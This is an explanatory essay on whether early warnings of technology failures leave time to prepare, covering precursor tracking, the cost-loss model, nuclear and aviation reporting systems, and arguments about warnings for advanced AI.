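# Early warnings of catastrophic technology failures: do they give time to prepare?

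## What an early warning is and when it is worth having

Many large technological failures follow smaller problems. Hot gas blew past the O-ring seals of the Space Shuttle's boosters on several launches before the one that destroyed *Challenger* in 1986. Concorde had about half a dozen recorded takeoffs with burst tyres or debris on the runway before its fatal crash. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, holds that serious accidents without such a history are rare, and that those which seem sudden mostly had a history that nobody recognised. An *early-warning signal* is an observation, made before a failure, that raises the estimated probability of that failure. Planners differ over how much to rely on such signals. Some would focus on finding and tracking them. Others would build protection now, since a warning may never come or may come too late. A third policy is to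 agree on a series of steps in advance and take each one when the evidence reaches a stated level.

A hypothetical town draws all its water through one pumping station. A sensor on the main pump measures vibration, and the reading rises above its usual range. The pump may be about to break, or the sensor may have worked loose. The town can hire temporary pumps and lay a bypass, but that costs money and takes two months, and nobody knows whether the pump will last that long. The reading also rose last year, and nothing happened. The town has to decide whether to spend the money.

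### Four kinds of signal

Most of the vocabulary comes from accident investigation. A *precursor* is an event or condition that forms part of the path to an accident but has not led to one so far. *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) uses a similar definition for nuclear power and aviation. Corcoran describes a precursor as a recipe with an ingredient missing, because either something that would have made matters worse was absent, or something that limits the damage worked, or both. A worn bearing in the town's pump is a precursor even if nobody has noticed it, but it becomes a signal only when someone does.

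A *near miss* is a precursor in which people escaped harm by chance or because the last remaining safeguard held. A driver who runs a red light at a busy crossing and hits nobody has had a near miss. So did the Millstone nuclear plant in the mid-1990s, when a steam pipe broke while the workers were at lunch. Near misses can recur for years. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, describes a popular airliner on which maintenance errors sometimes let the flaps and slats on the front edge of one wing drop in flight. This had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical moment. She and her students calculated how likely it was to happen during takeoff, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure. Carroll treats every precursor as a test of the remaining defences. A long run without an accident may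 mean that the defences are strong or that they have not yet faced a hard test, and without the calculation the airliner's record fitted either explanation.

Partial failures are less ambiguous because they do real damage, though less than the feared event would. The submarine USS *Squalus* sank after its hull lost integrity, and rescuers saved about half the crew. Corcoran counts that loss as a precursor to the sinking of USS *Thresher*, which killed everyone aboard. A series of partial failures or demonstrations, each closer to the full event than the last, is a *staged warning*.

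Writers on AI use the term *warning shot* for a limited harmful or alarming event that they expect to prompt action before a worse one. They disagree on how much harm it must involve. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to build general AI, uses it for a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by making people more worried. It calls any event that raises concern, whatever the damage, a "warning sign". The looser usage is better for planning, because most governments want a warning before a global catastrophe happens. The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* includes timing in its conditions for a useful warning shot, which must come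 early enough for people to react.

Statistical indicators are measured quantities that drift, such as the vibration of a pump or the density of smoke in a room, and they need no incident to give a warning. The risk estimate can depend heavily on which quantity is counted. Paté-Cornell and her student Paul Fischbeck studied the heat-shield tiles of the Space Shuttle after its first 33 flights. Maintenance crews had found a few very poorly bonded tiles, so the two researchers used weak bonding as their precursor. They put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. A NASA contractor later redid the analysis and counted tiles lost in flight instead. Only one had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more came off, and it went back to about 1 in 1,000. Lost tiles are closer to the accident than weakly bonded ones, but they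 are so much rarer that one or two losses can change the estimate by a factor of three. That statistical point holds even though this account comes from Paté-Cornell, who was a party to the dispute.

The remaining kind of signal is the *forecast*, a reasoned advance estimate of how likely a failure is. Paté-Cornell's December 1990 report to NASA, for example, gave the 1-in-1,000 figure and attributed about 85% of the tile risk to about 15% of the tiles, so technicians knew where to look first. The great advantage of a forecast is that it can precede any incident. But it depends on a model of how the technology behaves. A *capability jump*, a much faster rise in what a technology can do than its earlier trend suggested, can make that model obsolete before anyone has revised it.

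### Time, triggers and reserves

A signal of any kind is of practical use only if it leaves time to act. *Lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the failure. *Response time* is the time people need to decide on a protective measure and complete it. For the pumping station, response time includes the weeks the council spends arguing about the sensor as well as the two months for the bypass.

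A *trigger* is a measured level, fixed in advance, at which a stated response must begin. It shortens the delay between warning and response because people debate what to do before the measurement reaches that level. (Accident investigators also use the word for the event that sets off an accident.) Similarly, EU financial rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act set numerical thresholds for when a computer incident counts as material, and they add together related incidents that share a root cause. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) draws on those rules as a tested mechanism that AI governance could borrow.

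The other device is a *reserve*, meaning equipment, staff, legal powers or substitute technology that an organisation holds before it needs them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes four phases in China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, then monitoring and early warning, then response and rescue, and finally recovery. It makes sense to put preparedness before warning, because an organisation with nothing to deploy can do little with a warning.

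### The cost-loss model

About a century ago, meteorologists worked out what a warning is worth. Anders Ångström's 1922 paper "On the Effectivity of Weather Warnings" contained the ratio of the cost of protection to the value at risk. Few people knew the paper until *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) described it. By then, others had built the same idea into what forecasters call the cost-loss model.

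Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the standard rule for deciding when to protect against a bad event, such as ice on a road. Protection costs *C* whether or not the ice comes. Without protection, ice causes a loss *L*. If the probability of ice is *q*, doing nothing costs *qL* on average, so protecting is cheaper when *q* is greater than *C*/*L*. If protection prevents only part of the loss, that part replaces *L* in the rule.

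The resulting thresholds are often lower than people expect. Richardson collects estimates of the ratio of cost to loss from earlier studies, including 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers and 0.03 for drying raisins. A raisin grower should protect the crop whenever the chance of rain is above 3%, which means protecting it on many dry days. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate the ratio for Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour worth $10 and a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, the ratio is 0.1. The boy was right to shout at a 10% chance of a wolf, even if up to 90% of his shouts turned out to be false, but the villagers stopped responding when about two in three had been false.

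Many warnings carry no probability; an alarm either sounds or does not. Two further figures describe the quality of such warnings. The *hit rate* is the share of failures that a warning precedes. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of periods without a failure in which a warning comes anyway. It is easily confused with the share of warnings that prove false, which Roulston and Smith's villagers were counting, but the two can differ greatly for rare events. Richardson shows that a single accuracy score cannot show whether a forecast is useful, because its value depends on both rates, how common the event is and who is using it. In his example, five-day rain forecasts from the winter of 2001–02 gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, but gave no benefit to users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6.

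For failures of technology the model needs one more term, the chance of finishing in time. Write *p* for the base rate (the yearly chance of failure), *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate, *C* for the cost of protection, *A* for the loss that a completed response avoids, and *t* for the chance that the response is complete before the failure. Compared with never protecting, a policy of acting on every warning then saves each year, on average,

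*pH*(*tA* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*FC*.

The first part is the net gain in years when a warning precedes a real failure, and the second is the money spent on false alarms.

### The pumping station in numbers

Suppose the pump has a 2% chance of failing in any year, and a failure costs the town $100 million. Protection costs $3 million and prevents $60 million of that loss if the town finishes it in time. Without a sensor, the town can either protect the pump every year or never protect it. Protecting it every year costs $3 million plus an average of $0.8 million in losses that protection doesn't prevent, for a total of $3.8 million a year. Never protecting it costs an average of $2 million a year, so that is the better choice.

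If the town now adds a sensor with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, then over a thousand years it gets warnings of 16 of the 20 failures. It also gets false warnings in 49 of the 980 quiet years. So 16 of the 65 warnings are real, and a warning means about a 25% chance of failure. The threshold for acting is 3/60, or 5%, so the town should act on every warning, although about three in four will be false. Over the thousand years it spends 195 on protection, loses 640 in the failures it had warning of, and loses 400 in the other four. That averages 1.235 a year, compared with 2 without the sensor. Perfect warnings would reduce the figure to 0.86, so this sensor achieves about two thirds of the possible saving.

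If the town responds on time only half the time, eight of the 16 failures with a warning cost the full 100, and the yearly average rises to 1.715. If the town always responded on time but the sensor had half the hit rate, the average would be almost the same, at 1.691. Late responses are slightly worse because the town also pays 3 for each of those eight failures.

If responses are prompt but the false-alarm rate rises to 25%, the town responds to 245 false alarms in a thousand years, and the yearly cost is 1.823. The chance of failure after a warning is then only 6%, just above the 5% threshold at which acting is worthwhile. If responses are also late half the time, they avoid a loss of only 30 on average, so the threshold doubles to 3/30, or 10%. Acting on warnings then costs 2.303 a year, more than never protecting.

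| Sensor and response | Chance of failure after a warning | Chance needed to justify acting | Yearly cost if the town acts on warnings | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms, always on time | 25% | 5% | 1.235 | Act |
| 5% false alarms, on time half the time | 25% | 10% | 1.715 | Act |
| 25% false alarms, always on time | 6% | 5% | 1.823 | Act |
| 25% false alarms, on time half the time | 6% | 10% | 2.303 | Ignore (cost 2) |

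In the last row, the manager is right to ignore the warning. The hit rate is still 80%, though, so when the pump finally breaks, investigators will probably find a warning that the manager ignored. An ignored warning in an accident report is therefore evidence of bad judgement only if the signal was good enough, and the response fast enough, to make acting worthwhile.

In practice false alarms and lateness are linked, because the town chooses the vibration level at which the alarm sounds. Paté-Cornell gives the example of a smoke detector. People switch it off if it is too sensitive, but if it is not sensitive enough, the fire is well under way before anyone moves. Her earlier paper, *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986), treats the trade-off between false alerts and lead time as the central problem in designing a warning system. At the pumping station, if a lower alarm level made every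 response timely without changing the hit rate, the town could accept a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, four times the original figure, and still do no worse than with the precise alarm that is late half the time.

That calculation assumes that people keep responding to warnings, and they may not. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where more of the warnings have been false. Roulston and Smith build this into the model by assuming that more people comply when forecasters set a higher probability threshold for issuing warnings. In their simplest case, with cheap protection, the best threshold is about 58%, whereas the standard rule would put it close to zero. The British severe-weather service was using 60% for its early warnings. For rare events and impatient users, however, moving the threshold saves less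 than 5% of the expected cost, because near-certain forecasts of rare events hardly ever occur. On this model, withholding doubtful warnings to preserve public trust is reasonable for fairly common events but gains little for catastrophes.

The town could also reduce the delay by keeping spare pumps and pipes in a shed beside the station. Suppose this reserve costs 0.2 a year and makes every response timely. With the good sensor, it cuts the yearly cost from 1.715 to 1.235, and the saving of 0.48 is more than the reserve costs. With the poor sensor, the town was ignoring its warnings and paying 2 a year. The reserve would make those warnings worth acting on and lower the yearly cost to 1.823, but the saving of 0.177 is less than the reserve costs. The reserve also makes a better sensor more valuable. Replacing the poor sensor with the good one saves 0.285 a year without the reserve and 0.588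 with it. Because warnings and reserves raise each other's value, a planner who assesses either alone will tend to underrate it.

This holds for reserves that sit idle until a warning comes, but not for protection that works all the time. A second pump running permanently alongside the first, for example, would avoid the same 60 whenever the first one fails. That pump is worth 1.2 a year with no sensor, but only 0.435 with the good sensor and prompt responses already in place. Permanent protection is therefore worth less when warnings are better, so doubts about the warnings strengthen the case for it.

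### Unknown odds and losses beyond recovery

The figures above are all assumed, and real ones are hard to get for rare failures. If the town has recorded two pump failures and the sensor warned of both, its hit rate looks perfect, but a sensor with a true hit rate of 50% would produce the same record one time in four. Successful responses make the record even less reliable. When someone acts on a signal and nothing breaks, the success is rarely visible, as Paté-Cornell points out, and it can easily be recorded as a false alarm. She proposes a Bayesian approach, which involves judging the base rate, estimating how often the signal gives false alarms and how often it misses failures, and revising these estimates as evidence comes in. This makes it possible to do the calculation without a long statistical record, though the result is only as good as the judgements behind it.

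Uncertainty about the base rate matters less when the signal is good. With prompt responses, the good sensor's warnings are worth acting on at any base rate above about 0.3%, less than a sixth of the assumed 2%. The poor sensor's warnings are worth acting on only if the base rate is at least 1.6%. A town that cannot tell whether its pump fails once in fifty years or once in a hundred can therefore act on the good sensor with some confidence, but does not know whether to act on the poor one. If failures were ten times rarer and cost no more, even the good sensor's warnings would mean only a 3% chance of failure, and ignoring them would be cheaper. They would be worth acting on again if the rarer failure were also much larger, which is the usual assumption about catastrophes.

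The other gap is that the model minimises average expense over many years, which does not help a town that a single large loss would bankrupt. Richardson deals with this by replacing money with utility. The user scores the best outcome 1 and the worst 0, and places the others between them according to which gambles he or she would accept. Someone who dreads the large loss will then act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*, and Richardson thinks most users are like that. His results require that the consequences stay the same over time. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* relaxes that assumption by adding penalties for losses that build on one another and for trust that declines after repeated false alarms. It finds that the value of a forecast depends heavily on the assumptions about compounding.

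Utility is an adequate measure of a loss such as bankruptcy. It is much less help with a loss from which nobody recovers, because there is no agreed way to compare that loss with the expense of hiring some pumps. If the loss is treated as unlimited, the threshold for acting falls to zero, and any warning, however weak, would justify any expense. The rule then no longer separates good warnings from bad ones, which was its purpose. If the loss is treated as finite, the rule still implies that the worse and less reversible the failure, the lower the probability at which to act. How much lower is a matter of judgement, which the model does not settle.

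## The case that disasters send precursors worth tracking

Engineers try to design nuclear plants and airliners so that no single fault can cause a disaster. The strongest case for tracking precursors starts from this design. If a disaster needs several faults at once, some of them will occur together many times before all of them do. Operators can count these partial combinations, estimate how close each came to an accident, and repair the faults behind them.

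Suppose an accident requires three independent faults, each present on one day in a hundred. All three are present on only one day in a million, and the operator can expect about 300 days with exactly two faults for every accident. Repairs that halve the frequency of each fault make the accident eight times rarer.

### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner gave an early account of how such faults build up in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He studied official inquiries into British accidents and concluded that disasters usually have a long *incubation period*. During this time, events pile up that contradict what people believe about a hazard, but nobody notices them or understands how they fit together. Then another event sets off the disaster and exposes the earlier ones.

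Often somebody had seen the problem before the disaster. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) takes examples from a later edition of Turner's book, written with Nick Pidgeon, including a slide of mining waste that killed 144 people and a collision at a railway crossing that killed 11. People outside the organisations responsible had foreseen the danger and complained, but the organisations dismissed them.

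Turner worked backwards from accidents, which makes precursors look more obvious than they were at the time. The Academy's committee asked how organisations could find them before an accident. It held a workshop in July 2003, a few months after the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia*, and the papers by Corcoran, Carroll and Paté-Cornell came out of the same project. The committee argues that precursors are often easier to study than accidents. After a crash, the damage may be too severe for investigators to reconstruct what happened, and witnesses may be dead or unwilling to talk for fear of lawsuits. After a near miss, the machine is usually intact and people are more willing to talk.

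The committee also believed that precursor programmes often pay for themselves, but it knew of no comprehensive cost-benefit analysis. Other evidence that they work is suggestive at best. In *The Opportunity of Precursors*, Bagian (2004) notes that the US Navy lost about 54 aircraft per 100,000 flying hours in 1950 and about two in 1996. He worked on patient safety at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and he credits a systematic approach to preventing accidents. But aircraft and engines also changed a great deal over those 46 years, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed to the decline.

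A near-miss reporting programme has to decide how serious an event must be before anyone reports it. A high threshold leaves out some dangerous events, and a low one can swamp the analysts with trivial reports. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, suggest judging an event by how far it progressed towards an accident before it stopped. They also count hidden faults, such as a broken emergency generator at a nuclear plant, which does no harm until the main power fails.

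### Two warnings that did not reach the people who needed them

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the system held too much water, so they cut off the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its core survived. In March 1979 the corresponding valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators made the same mistake. This time the reactor was near full power, the leak continued for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

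The National Academy of Engineering attributes the repetition to poor communication. Davis-Besse's managers had documented their event and learned from it, but the managers of Three Mile Island never heard about it. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident found that the warning had reached Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors. An engineer there had written a memo 13 months before the accident urging the company to give operators clear instructions about the emergency cooling, but the company issued no new instructions. The Davis-Besse event gave 18 months of lead time, and the response would have been a few pages of guidance.

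A similar case in aviation left much less time to respond. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in poor weather, misunderstood their instructions and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountain and everyone on board died. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in much the same way and had only just missed the same mountain. They reported it to United's new internal safety programme, and the airline alerted all its pilots, but no channel existed for telling other airlines. Six weeks was enough for United to respond, so it would probably have been enough for TWA.

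These two cases are unusually favourable to tracking, because each precursor closely matched the later accident and the remedy was cheap. As the committee acknowledges, analysts who see only the earlier event must guess which further faults would have turned it into an accident, and they may guess wrong. But nobody at TWA or Three Mile Island had the chance to make that judgement.

The TWA crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from across American aviation. A pilot who misreads an altitude has good reason not to report it, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, can suspend the pilot's certificate. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how the system encourages pilots to report anyway. NASA runs the system with FAA funding. Reporting is voluntary, and a pilot who reports a possible infraction keeps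 the right to fly even if the FAA takes other action. This protection does not cover deliberate violations. The staff remove the names of people and airlines from the reports.

Retired pilots and air traffic controllers then read the reports. They pick out hazards that need immediate attention, and sometimes phone the person who filed a report for more detail. After an accident they search the database for near misses in similar conditions. National coverage lets them recognise patterns in events that would look isolated to any one airline. But because the data omit airline names, nobody can use them to find a fault in one airline's procedures. American Airlines had its own programme that could do this, because its managers, its pilots' union and the FAA worked on the reports together and could change the airline's procedures directly, whereas the national system can only advise. The national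 system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, but the finding did not reach the right officials at the FAA until several accidents had happened.

### How the nuclear regulator measures a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. Its method is more formal than aviation's because it assigns each event a probability. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, nuclear plants must report certain events, such as an unplanned shutdown or the failure of a safety system. The staff check each report against qualitative criteria and drop those that do not need analysis.

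For the rest, the staff need an estimate of the risk. If inspectors have rated the risk of a fault, the staff use that rating where they can. Otherwise they run a computer model of the plant, which contains the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would lead to core damage (overheating severe enough to damage the reactor's fuel). An analyst enters the failures that actually happened and leaves everything else at its usual chance of failure. The result is the probability that the remaining defences would have failed as well.

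If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, the staff calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, which is the chance of core damage given that disruption and any other faults present. If equipment was out of order but nothing disrupted the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. They count the fault as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million.

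For upsets, the threshold is one in a million or the plant's own figure for permanently losing both its feedwater and the condenser that normally carries away heat, whichever is higher. This keeps routine shutdowns off the list. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000, and it takes significant precursors into account in its reports to Congress.

### An invented plant with two generators

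A reactor needs electricity to run its cooling pumps even after it shuts down. Suppose a plant normally takes this power from the grid and has two backup diesel generators, either of which is enough. Each generator has a 2% chance of failing when needed. If both fail, there is a 5% chance that the operators cannot restore power or cool the core by other means in time.

If the grid fails while both generators are available, the chance of core damage is

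0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002, or 20 in a million.

If one generator is already out of service, only the other has to fail:

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1,000 in a million.

The same power cut is 50 times as dangerous when one generator is unavailable. It is then also a significant precursor, even if the remaining generator started normally and the staff saw nothing alarming.

Now suppose one generator is broken for three months and the grid does not fail. If the grid fails on average 0.03 times a year, the chance of a failure in those three months is 0.0075. The broken generator raises the chance of core damage after such a failure by 980 in a million. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 7 in a million, which is enough for the fault to count as a precursor, even though the generator was never needed. A one-week fault would add only about 0.6 in a million, and the generator would have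 to be out for about 12 days to reach the threshold.

| Event at the invented plant | Chance of core damage, per million | NRC category |
|---|---|---|
| Grid fails, both generators available | 20 | Precursor, if the plant's own threshold is lower |
| Grid fails, one generator out of service | 1,000 | Significant precursor |
| One generator out for three months, grid holds | 7 (increase) | Precursor |
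| One generator out for one week, grid holds | 0.6 (increase) | Not a precursor |

How long a fault lasts can matter more than how bad it looks. In May 2024, the Watts Bar 2 reactor had one of its two trains of heat-removal equipment out of service for planned maintenance when an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled the other. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records that inspectors judged the error to have very low safety significance and that it did not count as a precursor.

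### Ten years of precursors

American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. The NRC's staff screened out 141 and identified nine precursors by analysing the other 24. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a fault for which the plant had filed no event report. Two of the ten were still preliminary when the NRC published its analysis. Six of the ten involved diesel generators or the ventilation of their rooms.

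The Waterford plant in Louisiana shows how the method treats dramatic events. In March 2024 a transformer there failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. One of the plant's two sets of safety equipment lost its outside power, and a diesel generator took over. The fire burned for 41 minutes. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million for upsets, so the fire did not count as a precursor. In October a generator at the same plant failed during a routine 24-hour test. Nothing else happened, but the NRC estimated that the fault had lasted 94 days, and the generator failure was the tenth precursor.

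Thresholds partly explain the difference. A hidden fault with a figure of 6 in a million would have counted as a precursor. The list of precursors can therefore leave out one event and include a less risky one.

Hunter reports 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. None of the categories shows a statistically significant increase. He concludes that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. That may be right, but there are so few precursors that a real increase could easily go undetected. Generator failures, for example, produced 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the 1990–1992 record, yet they show no statistically significant trend.

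The risk is also very unevenly spread. Two important precursors, both losses of power from the grid, account for about 65% of the decade's total, and the other 72 precursors account for about 35%. Without those two, the count would have been only 3% lower, but the risk would have been about two thirds lower.

An organisation that counts incidents therefore counts mostly small ones. A falling count might reassure managers while the few events that carry most of the risk become more common. Adding up the probabilities, as the NRC does in an annual index, measures risk more directly, but a handful of events then dominates the total.

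Suppose important precursors occur at random, on average twice a decade, and each carries the same risk. About one decade in seven will have none, and about one in seven will have four or more. If the index is scaled so that an average decade scores 100, a decade with none scores 35 and one with four scores 165. The risk would appear to vary almost fivefold even though the plants had not changed. The index is more relevant than the count, but detecting any but the largest trends takes much more than a decade of data.

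The 72 smaller precursors still matter. When the grid fails, the generators are the main protection left, and at the invented plant one missing generator makes a power cut 50 times as dangerous. Engineers can use records of small failures to find what needs repair before the next power cut. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Operating Experience* found that the agency uses such records effectively when it inspects generators, although it could improve its guidance. It is sensible to investigate each large incident in detail as well, without waiting for a trend.

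Hunter's figures are now one edition old, since the NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a partial picture of 2025. It covers incidents that the agency considers significant for public health or safety, based partly on whether they were significant precursors. The NRC found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria, which suggests that no precursor reached one in 1,000 that fiscal year.

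The agency also grades whole plants. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the top category for 2025 and five in the next category down. According to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*, one of the five was Hope Creek 1, where the operator had not properly dealt with water getting into a generator's oil system. Generator problems evidently continued, though these grades cannot be converted into a number of precursors.

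### Failures that nobody has modelled

A precursor count covers only the accident paths that someone has put into the model. If nobody has imagined how a fault could contribute to core damage, the model will give it too low a probability. Staff may even screen out the report before anyone runs the model. The National Academy of Engineering accepts this point and warns that a single hidden flaw can make a technology much less safe than people believed. Hunter notes that the programme found no new ways for components to fail, but this is reassuring only if the screening would have let a report of one through.

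The best reply is that reports of unexpected events can reveal kinds of failure missing from the model, which engineers can then add. The committee therefore recommends that even strict reporting systems accept reports of surprising events that seem severe. Bagian describes a hospital patient who was pinned against a magnetic resonance scanner because the "sandbags" holding him in place contained magnetic particles instead of sand. The Department of Veterans Affairs had no earlier reports of such a problem in its scanner rooms, so a statistical analysis would have rated it unimportant. Instead, its staff visited hospitals and found that similar problems were common, with pens and paper clips flying out of people's pockets towards the scanners. The department then sent instructions to all its hospitals.

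Real events can also be used to correct a model's assumptions. The calculation for the invented plant assumes that the two generators fail independently, so both should fail about four of every 10,000 times the plant needs them. Suppose one generator failure in 20 has a cause, such as contaminated fuel, that disables both. Both would then fail about 14 times in 10,000, and the chance of core damage after a grid failure would rise from 20 to about 68 in a million. A regulator with records from many plants could notice the extra double failures and correct the model before an accident happened.

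These replies work best for a technology with a long operating history and many similar installations, such as American reactors. For a new technology there may be no model to correct, and the committee doubts that anyone can define precisely in advance which events people should report. Staff can still collect reports of surprising events and look into them, as Bagian's colleagues did, but they cannot say with any confidence whether an event had a one in 1,000 or a one in a million chance of becoming a disaster. The case for collecting precursors therefore still holds, but the case for ranking them by probability is much weaker.

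### Reports that people choose not to make

The other serious objection is that tracking precursors depends on people reporting them, and they may prefer not to. A report can lead to punishment or become evidence in court that an organisation knew about a problem and did nothing. The National Academy of Engineering notes that some organisations may therefore rely on spoken warnings. Making reports compulsory does not solve this. Bagian quotes Charles Billings, who founded the aviation reporting system, as saying that "in the final analysis all reporting is voluntary". People report an event if others saw it and they fear a penalty for silence, or if they think reporting will do some good.

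Organisations can change these incentives. The Department of Veterans Affairs promised not to use safety investigations to punish staff, except for crimes, acts under the influence of drink or drugs, and deliberately unsafe acts, which it handled separately. Reporting then rose 30-fold, and near misses went from 0.05% of reports to 95%. Bagian does not claim to have proved that the new rules caused the rise in reporting, and the department had also begun to act on what it learned. The share of its in-depth investigations that led to any action rose from less than half to more than 99%.

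This is encouraging for anyone who wants to find hazards, but it makes the number of voluntary reports a poor measure of how often things go wrong. The rise in reports doesn't mean the hospitals became 30 times more dangerous. A fall in reports could mean either that people have fewer accidents to fear or that they have stopped trusting the system. Tamuz makes the same point about aviation, where some pilots seem to file brief reports mainly to protect themselves from the FAA.

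The NRC's figures are less vulnerable to this problem. A reactor shutdown is hard to hide, plants are legally required to report, and inspectors check on them. The programme also assesses risk whether or not the operator was to blame. After a generator failure in 2023 at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the NRC concluded that the operator's conduct had not clearly caused the fault, so no formal finding provided a risk rating. The staff calculated the risk themselves and recorded a precursor for each of the plant's two reactors.

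Even so, the count depends partly on inspection. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024, and about half of those in the past decade, were based on inspection findings. Without such a finding, the Waterford generator might not have been counted. The NRC is now planning changes to its inspection programme, partly in response to an executive order to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". If inspectors then look less often or less closely, the count could fall even if the number of faults stays the same.

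## The case for preparing without waiting for a warning

Tracking precursors helps only if somebody recognises them before the accident. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that people usually can't do this with technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a *tightly coupled* system, each event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to think. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because its departments can usually wait a week while someone sorts out a problem.

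Operators of a complex plant see odd readings all the time, and most mean nothing. Often they learn which reading mattered only after an accident. Perrow's leading example was Three Mile Island, where more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The relief valve's indicator showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Perrow doubted that more safeguards would help much, because each one adds parts that can interact in new ways. He recommended giving up nuclear power.

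Perrow's own example does not fit his argument perfectly. An engineer at the reactor's supplier had understood the danger 13 months before the accident, after the Davis-Besse event. The system was too complex for the operators to understand in the minutes they had, but the engineer had months to study an earlier failure. Perrow's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust warnings that arrive during an accident, and to worry about new technologies, which have no earlier failures to study.

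### Smoke without an alarm

Even people who notice a danger may not act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of AI development, argued in 2017 that a fire alarm solves this problem. A ringing alarm is rather weak evidence of a fire, weaker than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone in the building knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. Yudkowsky predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, would be preceded by plenty of evidence but never by a shared signal that let people act without looking foolish.

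He relied on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, published in 1968. They asked male students to fill in questionnaires in a waiting room and then let smoke in through a wall vent. Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 reported the smoke. Ten others each waited with two actors who ignored it, and only one of the ten reported it. In another version, three real subjects waited together, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups. If people in groups had been as likely to act as people on their own, someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups.

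The samples were small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Yudkowsky thinks people stay put for fear of looking foolish, but the original study suggests a slightly different explanation. The students who stayed told the researchers they had decided there was no fire. They took the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or, in two cases, a "truth gas". Latané and Darley concluded that each student had treated the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. If that is right, permission to leave would not have been enough, because the students also needed a reason to believe there was a fire.

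Yudkowsky does not expect experts to supply that reason. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Two hand-picked cases can't show how often experts are wrong, but Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Researchers asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while others asked when machines could do every task gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The first group first had to estimate dates for several individual occupations, which may have made their answer later. Even so, a planner could hardly base a schedule on either number.

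Forecasts can also be useless for timing even when they contain no mistakes. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the 1 appears. Suppose a dangerous breakthrough has a steady 5% chance of arriving each year, and preparations take ten years. A government that starts today has a 60% chance of finishing before the breakthrough. If it waits five years for a clearer sign, the chance falls to 46%, and no clearer sign will come because the yearly chance never changes. Real technologies presumably give more clues than a die does, so this is an extreme case.

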